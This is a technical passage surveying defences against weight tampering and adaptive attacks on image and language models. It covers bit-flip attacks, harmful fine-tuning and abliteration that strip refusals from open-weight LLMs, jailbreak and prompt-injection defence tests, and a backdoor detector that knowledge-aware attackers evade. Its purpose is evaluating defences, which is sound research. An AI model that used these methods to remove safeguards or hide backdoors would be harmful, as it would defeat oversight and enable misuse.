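Wu and colleagues proposed the method in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) to make robustness carry over from training images to new ones, not to defend against someone who edits the weights. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the improvement mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Small weight perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones lowered it significantly,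 according to the paper because the network uses up capacity withstanding the weight changes. A developer who raises γ to stop a weight attacker may therefore make the model easier to fool through its inputs.

In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) analysed how changes to a network's weights affect the margin between the scores of two classes. They used the analysis to design a training loss that makes networks more robust to these changes.

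In the example network, the second-layer weights are (1, −1) and the activations are (2, 0.5), so the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An attacker who can change each second-layer weight by a fraction γ can lower the score by up to 2γ + 0.5γ = 2.5γ, which flips the decision once γ exceeds 0.6.

The effects of weight changes in different layers multiply. If the attacker can change the weights of both layers by the same fraction γ, the lowest score is 2(1 − γ)² − 0.5(1 + γ)², and the decision flips once γ exceeds one third. In a network with dozens of layers, much smaller changes may be enough.

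### One large change

An attacker can change a single weight instead of spreading the change over all of them. Reversing the sign of the first of the two second-layer weights, from 1 to −1, takes the score from 1.5 to −2.5. This changes the weight by 200%, and a developer who trained with a γ of 0.1 never simulated a change that large.

Even perfect training against changes spread across the weights would not stop this attack. Suppose training produces the second-layer weights (1, 1), which give a score of 2.5. Shrinking both by a fraction γ lowers the score to 2.5(1 − γ), which stays positive until γ reaches 1. No other weights could keep the score positive at γ = 1, because the attacker could then set them all to zero. But changing only the first weight from 1 to −1 still lowers the score to −1.5.

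A larger network can avoid depending on any one weight. If 100 weights each contribute 0.015 to a score of 1.5, reversing one of them lowers the score by only 0.03, and the attacker has to reverse more than 50 to flip the decision.

However, the way computers store numbers allows much larger changes than a reversal. The size of a 32-bit floating-point number depends on its exponent, and flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Attacks that flip stored bits are called bit-flip attacks. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage, because flipping the top bit then moves a weight by about half of the permitted range, but that can still be enough for an attacker. If the example network stores its second-layer weights on a scale from −1 to 1, one flip takes the first weight from 1 to about 0 and the score to about −0.5.

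### Defending a stored file

In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) tested image networks against three kinds of weight change. Sparse attacks flip a few carefully chosen bits. Continuous attacks use PGD to make small changes to many weights. Structured attacks change whole channels (groups of weights that compute one feature) in a coordinated way.

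One of the older defences in the comparison, Aegis, combines special training with a network that can give its answer from several layers. It had the lowest attack success rate against bit flips, which it was built to stop, but not against the other two kinds of attack. Under structured attacks, some of the older defences did worse than no defence. The comparison may be unfair to Aegis, because on one CIFAR-10 network it lowered ordinary accuracy by 17.2 points in these tests, compared with 1.26 in its original paper.

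The defence that Duan and colleagues propose, ParDef, involves no adversarial training and works on a finished model. It has three parts:

- It shuffles and rescales the network's channels with a secret key, which leaves the outputs the same but makes the most sensitive weights harder to find.
- It stores the weights as 8-bit numbers with an error-correcting code.
- It adds slight random noise to the weights several times for each input and averages the answers.

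The table gives results for a small CIFAR-10 network. An attack succeeds on an image if the network classified it correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. In the last column, the attacker knows how the defence works and adapts to several of its parts at once, but doesn't have the key.

| Change to the weights | No defence | ParDef |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flipped bits | 82.3% | 48.1% |
| Five channels changed together | 93.4% | 60.5% |
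| Small changes to many weights | 20.4% | 9.8% |

The protected file holds about 4.6 million bits, so the attacker in the first row flipped roughly one bit in 90,000 and still made the network fail on nearly half of the images. The spread-out changes did the least damage, though the three budgets aren't directly comparable.

Each part of ParDef mainly helps against one kind of attack. In tests with a less informed attacker, removing the error-correcting code raised the success rate of bit flips from 22% to 69%. Removing the secret shuffling raised the rate for structured changes from 18% to 68%, and removing the averaging raised it for spread-out changes from 16% to 42%.

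The error-correcting code repaired roughly two thirds of the damaged blocks and detected nearly all the rest. ParDef should refuse to load a model with a block it can't repair, so the success rates in the table presumably overstate how often a tampered model would run. But the attacker could still put the model out of service. An operator can also detect any change to the file by keeping a cryptographic hash of the original somewhere the attacker can't reach.

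These checks cover changes made before the model loads. Duan and colleagues do not address attacks on a model already in memory, and they get the strongest protection only when secure hardware holds the key. None of this helps against someone who downloads an open-weight model, because that person decides which checks to run.

### Simulating harmful fine-tuning

The usual way to remove safeguards from an open-weight language model is to fine-tune it on harmful answers until it stops refusing. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a defence against this, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to the description in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), each step of training goes roughly as follows:

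1. Pick a fine-tuning attack from a set prepared for training, and run several steps of it on a copy of the model.
2. Measure how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Update the original weights, from before the attack, so that the attacked copy would prefer refusals more.
4. In the same update, penalise the original model for predicting harmless text less well and for moving its activations away from where they started.

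In symbols, with a(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack a:

min over θ of E [ safety loss at a(θ) ] + λ · (loss on harmless text at θ)

Adversarial weight perturbation simulates only small changes to the original weights, whereas TAR simulates the sequence of updates a real attacker would make, which can change the weights much more.

The simulated attack still has to end after a limited number of steps. In the earlier poisoning example, one training step on a mislabelled input took the score from 1.5 to about −2, and an attacker who fine-tunes the second layer can do the same. If the developer prepares for this by tripling both second-layer weights, the score starts at 4.5 and is still 0.3 after one step, but a second step takes it to about −2.1. The developer has to keep increasing the weights to withstand more steps, while the attacker only has to continue fine-tuning.

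A language model is far more complicated than the example, and TAR looks for weights that slow fine-tuning down, not just larger weights. But the example shows why resistance to the simulated steps doesn't guarantee resistance to a longer attack. Kuo and colleagues simulated between 4 and 16 steps when they trained their own TAR models, and an attacker can easily run hundreds.

### How TAR did in later tests

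Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to restrict knowledge that could help someone make weapons and, separately, to keep a model's refusals in place. They concluded that it was the first method to remain robust under the attacks they tried. But the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell sharply, from 67.3% to 54.7%, according to Hossain and colleagues, who quote the original results.

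Other researchers had less success with TAR. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided not to use it as a comparison because it was delicate and required a lot of computation. They cite separate tests by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. Other defences have also held up poorly in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

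The attacker can fine-tune a model in two main ways. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves each chosen weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. The product can still change every entry in W, but only in a restricted pattern.

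Limiting the attacker to LoRA fine-tuning makes little difference. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack on each of 21 models. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. The average was 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA fine-tuning. A defence that stopped only full fine-tuning would therefore give little protection, especially as LoRA takes less computing power.

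The most effective attack on average, with a score of 0.84, taught models to comply with requests presented as educational. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including the five with added defences. Larger models weren't safer in a small follow-up test, where LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B's score to 0.93. Even fine-tuning on ordinary book text weakened models' safeguards.

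TAR did better than most of the other defences in the benchmark, but not by enough to make it practical. Under the worst attack, the model released by its developers scored 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without a defence. Some of its safety training survived, since it refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering and the undefended model refused 10%. But it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Guessing would give about 10%, because most questions have ten options. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient grading raised the score to only 24%.

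TAR's measured benefit also depends on the judge. It was much larger with a different automatic judge, under which the average score over the malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. But when Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves with the original paper's settings, the average under the first judge fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not fall on two others.

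### Removing the refusal direction

TAR trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, but an attacker who holds the weights can change them in other ways. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations. An attacker can use a technique called abliteration to edit the weights and remove that direction without any fine-tuning.

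Kuo and colleagues tried it on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One had only its original safety training, one had TAR, and one had SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They edited one layer at a time. The table gives attack success rates on harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Model | No attack | One random setting | Best of 96 settings |
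|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | – | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 5% | 26% |

The 96 settings combine 32 layers with three strengths. In the last column, a prompt counts as a success if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. TAR's rise from 5% to 26% therefore applies to an attacker who collects 96 answers to every question and can recognise a useful one. Someone with their own copy of the model could do this. However, a single random edit to TAR achieved nothing, and the ten best settings, chosen on a separate set of prompts, reached only 15%. SEAM was much weaker, since the single best setting chosen on those prompts succeeded 58% of the time.

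The comparison also favours the attack, because the unedited model apparently had only one try at each prompt. Another language model judged the answers, and more tries give it more chances to mark a harmless answer as harmful. If it did so for 0.3% of harmless answers, 96 independent tries would produce at least one false success on about 25% of prompts. The edited models' answers aren't independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but the paper doesn't report how often the unedited model would succeed with 96 tries.

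The paper reports inconsistent results for TAR on two other sets of prompts. On AdvBench, the success rate with all 96 settings is 62% in one table and 68% in two others. On HarmBench, it is 33% in one and 77% in the others. The higher HarmBench figure is more plausible, because the best of only five random settings already succeeds 52% of the time, and adding settings can't lower that. The unedited TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of the HarmBench prompts, so the attack raised that rate only slightly if the lower figure is right, but more than doubled it if the higher one is.

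TAR's resistance also depended on the model. In tests on BeaverTails with smaller models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 16% of the time against Llama with TAR, 26% against Qwen and 76% against Gemma.

Kuo and colleagues argue that defences like TAR and SEAM leave harmful knowledge in the model and mainly suppress its use. If so, an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing and doesn't need to teach it anything. TAR's greater resistance suggests that training against one kind of weight change can help against another, but the protection was incomplete. The TAR model was also less capable, scoring 47% on MMLU compared with 68% for the model without an added defence.

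### Adding the new attack to training

Adversarial training can also simulate abliteration, as Kuo and colleagues did with ART (abliteration-resistant tuning). ART finds the layer where removing the refusal direction makes harmful answers most likely, simulates the removal there, and updates the original weights to make those answers less likely. A second loss trains the unedited model to keep giving good answers.

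The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on BeaverTails.

| Model | Success after harmful fine-tuning | Success after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART lowered the success rate of abliteration by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both, although two thirds of the abliteration attacks still succeeded. The fine-tuning test was fairly mild, because only 10% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful.

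These figures come from a different judge than the earlier ones, which may explain much of the gap between the 83% here for abliteration against TAR and the 26% in the previous test. A developer should therefore compare success rates only within one table.

On the smaller Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% when used alone and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. ART alone also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

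TamperBench offers some independent support for the result on fine-tuning. One of its defended models was trained with ReFAT, another method that simulates the removal of refusals during training. After malicious tampering (mostly fine-tuning in this benchmark), the model refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Duan and colleagues, for example, say they aim to increase the amount of corruption an attacker needs, not to make attacks impossible. This argument is strong when the file is on a guarded server, where every additional change takes time and may expose the intruder.

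Adversarial training gives weaker protection to an open-weight model, because the attacker works on a private copy, with no deadline and no one watching. After one person removes the safeguards, they can publish the altered model for others to download, so any extra work the training creates for attackers may have to be done only once.

Protection also depends on how much fine-tuning the attacker does. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and then tested them against it. A version of TAR reduced the harmfulness score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Booster, which trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, reduced the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, which allowed up to 1,024 steps on purely harmful data, no version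 of either defence brought the score below 0.82.

These defences may therefore be worthwhile for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, since it can limit the number of steps and screen the data. They could also reduce accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning. They offer very little protection against a determined attacker who has the weights, and any loss of ability affects everyone who uses the model.

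### Removing the knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents about biology that could help someone cause harm. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective filter, used in the final phase of training, passed suspicious documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

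The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions, used as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The best defences added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues directly compared circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, and a combination of circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Both defences quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not affect filtering. The experiment did not include TAR, although the researchers consider the combined method similar to it, except that the two simulate different kinds of attacker.

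The difference makes sense if fine-tuning mostly restores access to knowledge that a model already has. An attacker who faces a filtered model has to teach it the missing material, which requires collecting the right text and training on a lot of it. The argument that a defense makes attacks harder is stronger here, because the attacker has to supply expertise as well as computing power. Computing power alone isn't much of an obstacle, since the longest fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around a hundred dollars at, say, three dollars per GPU-hour.

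An attacker can also get around filtering without changing the weights. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the filtered topics, hoping this would make the real knowledge harder to teach. It did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

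Filtering can't replace TAR for a model that already exists, because it has to happen before pretraining. It is best suited to specialised knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest of the data, and the tests covered only one such subject in fairly small models. It is less suited to abuse that relies on ordinary skills, such as writing a threatening letter, because removing those skills would make the model useless for legitimate work. To prevent that kind of abuse, an open-weight model depends on refusals, and an attacker with the weights can still remove most of them.

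## Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Developers often test a defence with published attacks designed for other models. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can give a very different result. TAR, for example, looked much weaker once outside researchers chose the attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also point out, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, that an attacker needs only one attack that works, whereas a defender has to show that no attack does. Experiments can't show that, so a developer can report at most that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed.

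### The test, step by step

1. Write down what the attacker can change, what the attacker can read, and how large the changes may be. The claim should be specific enough for someone else to disprove, such as "60% accuracy when the attacker can read every weight and change each pixel by up to 8/255".
2. Attack the complete system, including any filter, random step or clean-up of the input that will run when people use the model.
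3. Check that the gradients are informative, meaning that following them really does raise the loss.
4. Design at least one attack for this particular defence, after settling every detail of the defence. If the defence changes later, design a new attack.
5. If the attacker can alter training data, let the attacker train surrogates with the same defence and prepare the poison on those, as Geiping and colleagues did.
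6. Run several attacks and count an example as lost if any of them succeeds on it.
7. Raise the budget until the attack should succeed, and check that it does.
8. Report performance without an attack, and the extra computation for training and for use, next to the result under attack.

Each step can fail in a way that leaves a trace in the results:

| Step | What a failed check looks like |
|---|---|
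| Reach, knowledge and budget | Robustness is high, but the simulated attacker couldn't change the part that a real one would |
| Complete system | The only attacks come from the model without its defence |
| Gradients | One large step does more damage than many small ones, or an attack without gradients beats one that uses them |
| Attack designed for the defence | Every attack in the test is older than the defence |
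| Poisoner's surrogate | Poison from an ordinary surrogate fails, but poison from a defended surrogate works |
| Any successful attack counts | The reported robust accuracy is simply the lowest result for a single attack |
| Larger budget | Accuracy levels off well above zero as the budget grows |
| Clean performance and cost | A low attack success rate appears without the accuracy on unaltered inputs |

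For images, the seventh step must end with accuracy at zero, because an attacker with no limit on the change can replace the picture with one from another class. A developer can run a similar test for poisoning by raising the poisoned share of the data, and for harmful fine-tuning by adding training steps. Text has no obvious maximum change, but the developer can at least check that the same attack breaks the model without the defence.

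### Misleading gradients

PGD uses the gradient to choose the direction of each step. A defence can make the gradient unreliable without making the model harder to fool, and the example network shows how easily this happens.

Suppose a developer multiplies both second-layer weights by 100. The score for the input (1, 0.5) rises from 1.5 to 150, but the network makes the same decisions as before, and an attacker can still flip this one with a budget just above 0.5. PGD no longer finds the change. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to the probability that the network gives the wrong class, which has fallen from 0.18 to about 10⁻⁶⁵. That is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer rounds it to zero. If PGD starts from the unaltered input, it stays there, and the network seems robust at any budget. Raising the budget to 1 exposes the error, because the attack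 still fails when it should succeed easily. Attacking the score instead of the loss fixes the problem, because the score's gradient does not vanish.

Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for cases where the design of the defence causes the problem. They describe three causes and a way around each:

- Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real operation forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
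- Others make random choices, so a gradient from one run says little about the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- A third group repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the long chain.

The researchers then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose developers claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

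The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255, in line with what they had reported. The other, which trained partly on attacks prepared against an earlier model, kept 15% at half that budget. That is weak protection, but its developers had claimed only 16%. PGD training was therefore the only defence in this comparison to remain substantially robust, apart from the partly broken one, which used the much easier MNIST digits.

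Adversarial training can still give a false result if the simulated attack is poor. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which ordinary PGD can't handle. Its developers built a special attack for the encoded images, trained against it and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30% with a better attack, well below the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding. The developers' own results had already suggested that their attack was weak. Adversarial images made on a different model lowered accuracy further, to 67%, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

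Randomness also tends to make a defence look stronger than it is. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its accuracy was 32.8% under the strongest attack its developers tried. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one that averaged over the random choices, and accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

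### AutoAttack as a minimum

Many developers of image models now start with AutoAttack, a set of attacks designed to need no tuning, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found two common reasons why PGD overestimates robustness even when the defence isn't designed to hide gradients.

One weakness of standard PGD is its fixed step size. Large steps explore well but can't settle on the point where the loss is highest, and small steps may never get near it. Croce and Hein's version of PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, checks its progress at set intervals, and halves the step when the loss stops rising often enough. It then continues from the highest-loss point found so far.

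The second is the usual training loss, which fails on confident models as it does on the rescaled example network. Croce and Hein replaced it with a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by 100. Across 43 models, robust accuracy averaged 54.8% under the best standard version of PGD. The new step rule alone lowered this to 54.0%, and adding the new loss lowered it much further, to 48.5%.

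AutoAttack combines the improved PGD under both losses with two older attacks. One of them, Square Attack, uses the model's scores and no gradients, so it can reveal when a model's gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

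Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. It runs the same four attacks on every model, so they aren't tailored to the weaknesses of a particular defence. A developer who uses only AutoAttack hasn't tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Attacks built for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues broke a series of published defences by tuning the attack to each in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Croce, Gowal and colleagues did the same in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) for nine defences that run an optimisation each time the model makes a prediction. Some of these defences clean the input before it reaches the model, and others adjust the model.

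One of these defences adds corrections to the activations at every layer to undo the distortion an attack causes. Its developers claimed 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against small perturbations of up to 2/255. They had prepared the attacks on the network without the corrections and then tried them on the defended one, arguing that attacking the complete system wasn't feasible. The trained models weren't public, so Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence as best they could and measured 34.5% under the same kind of test.

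They then computed an approximate gradient with the corrections included. With the attack still at 20 PGD steps, robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%. Croce and Hein's improved PGD lowered it to 5.6%. The rebuilt version may have been somewhat weaker than the original, but that can't explain why accuracy dropped from one attack to another on the same model.

The table lists six of the nine defences. All results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except the first row, which uses 2/255. The fourth column shows how the same model does without the added defence.

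| What the defence does at each prediction | Reported robust accuracy | After re-testing | Model without the defence | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0% | 59 times longer |
| Cleans the input with the help of a second training task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518 times longer |
| Cleans the input with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176 times longer |
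| Passes features through a layer built for stability | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times longer |
| Alters the input to lower confidence in wrong answers | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times longer |
| Alters the input to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times longer |

In the last three rows, the defence was added to an adversarially trained model, and nearly all the robustness comes from that model. Two of the three additions made the model slightly less robust. A developer who reported only the second column would have credited the addition with protection that adversarial training provided. Testing the model with and without each component avoids this mistake.

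The fourth row also shows that standard software can give misleading results when used for a purpose it wasn't built for. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool a model. The developers had run it on the adversarially trained model and passed the results to the defended one, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. Under this test, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points over the plain model. When they passed only altered images, they measured 52.2%, a loss of almost two points.

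### Counting the successes

A result of "0%" depends on how many times the attacker tried. Suppose that 20 attacks all fail, as in several of Geiping and colleagues' experiments. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true success rate could therefore be as high as 13.9%, with 95% one-sided confidence. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. A developer would need to see 59 attempts in a row fail to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

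If an attack succeeds 90% of the time without a defence, twenty trials are enough to show that the defence reduces its success rate, but too few to support a claim that the attack never works. The calculation also covers only the attack that the developer ran, so even a thousand failures of a weak attack don't limit the success rate of a stronger one.

The sixth step of the procedure needs a different calculation, in which a developer records the outcome of every attack on each image and counts the images that survive them all. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from the attacks' success rates alone. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 test images. Robust accuracy is 80% if both break the same 20 images and 60% if they have no image in common. If their successes are independent, the expected robust accuracy is 64%, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the images survive both.

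Different attacks often succeed on many of the same images. Croce and colleagues ran two attacks on the defence in the fifth row of the table, using three base models. Counting an image as lost if either attack succeeded lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points compared with the stronger attack alone. But the two attacks were closely related, and a more varied pair could overlap less.

The judge's mistakes also add up when attempts are combined, as in the abliteration tests, so for a fair comparison the unattacked model should get the same number of attempts.

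### Defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who knew the defence. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. In the new tests, they were above 90% for most of the 12.

They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Gradients are still an unreliable guide for text, so they relied mainly on three other methods:

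- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed an attack, saw the defended system's response and a score, and tried again. It had five attempts per session and 32 sessions for each example, which makes 160 attempts, and its own weights were updated along the way.
- In the search attack, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each case.
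- In a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people tried to trick agents by hand.

The researchers class three of the 12 as defences that train the model on attacks. Circuit Breakers, built to stop jailbreaks, failed on every request they used from HarmBench. StruQ, built to stop prompt injection, failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign also defends against prompt injection. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

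MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with further training, so comparing the two models shows what that training achieved. The median in the last column excludes cases where the search failed.

| Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

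The training seems to remove most of the risk from the fixed attack. It reduces the risk from the search by only four percentage points, though it more than doubles the number of queries the attacker needs. That increase might help an operator who blocks an account after a few suspicious attempts, but the test included no such limit. Nasr and colleagues don't count the increase as security, because almost anyone can make 37 queries.

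GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted the search better than the specially trained model. It would also have scored perfectly if tested only against the fixed attack. Both results apply to models from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

These results don't show that the min-max approach fails for language models. Nasr and colleagues compare the three defences with early work on images, where developers trained against ready-made or weak attacks and the protection soon failed. They contrast this with training that searches for a new worst case inside the training loop, which has given real robustness to the kinds of attack it simulates. The contrast isn't absolute, because the developers of the three defences did use optimisation to produce some of their training examples. The latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues, which attacks the current model at every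 step, wasn't among the 12 defences, so it still needs a test of this strength.

MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the method and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

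At least one human participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison somewhat favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

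Automated attacks also need checking for false successes. In the tests on StruQ, the attacking model got a high score by exploiting a general habit of language models rather than a weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The researchers left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because a planted instruction can't change the plan and the attack would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task. Unlike adversarial training, which teaches the model to withstand attacks, they reduce what the attacker can change.

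### Testing with the wrong reach

Even a well-designed attack gives a misleading result if the test attacker has less access than a real one. For example, the federated model of Kim and colleagues withstood attacks from outsiders much better than attacks from participants. In another case, a test of ordinary loss did not detect the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single pipeline stage.

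*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a clear example, though with a detector instead of adversarial training. The detector searches a fine-tuned language model's weights for a backdoor's trigger phrase, without running the model. It compares the early layers with those of the original model and picks out the token whose treatment has changed most unusually.

| What the attacker did | Models in which the detector named part of the trigger |
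|---|---|
| Planted the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the early layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left all the layers that the detector reads unchanged, and disguised this with other changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the backdoor to keep the detector's measurement low | 0 of 8 |

A developer who ran only the first test would report a perfect detector. The third attacker evaded the detector by choosing which layers to alter, although one version of the disguise broke the backdoor in half of the models that used it. The fourth attacker used knowledge of the detector, and the backdoor still worked every time without reducing ordinary accuracy. Khilar, an independent researcher, used small models and an artificial task, and tried the fourth attack on only eight models. The results still rule out relying on the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

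The opposite error is to give the attacker more reach than the claim allows. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each paper set on the attacker, because breaking a defence with larger changes than its developers considered doesn't disprove their claim. The result may still be useful if real attackers can make such changes.

Attackers with different reach can also work together. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of such collusion, describes how someone who poisons the training data can make a later attack on the finished model easier. Tao and colleagues' hypocritical perturbations have this effect. A developer who tests poisoning and evasion separately could miss the interaction. If both are possible, the test should include training a model on poisoned data and then attacking it through its inputs.

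### What developers of backdoor defences usually test

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds from leading AI and security conferences. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The review's introduction says such tests almost never happen, which its own count contradicts. But the count doesn't measure how hard the simulated attackers tried, so probably no more than 58% of the papers include a convincing test.

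Other testing and reporting habits make the results look better than they should. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The two most common attacks, BadNets and the blended trigger, date from 2017, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Papers rarely tested attacks with correct labels. Only 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported accuracy on clean data. Few gave running times, and most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

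Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and three datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one of the best defences kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, combined a very low attack success rate with useful accuracy. The others either left the backdoor working or made the model too inaccurate to be useful. A developer who had tested them only on MNIST would not have seen these failures.
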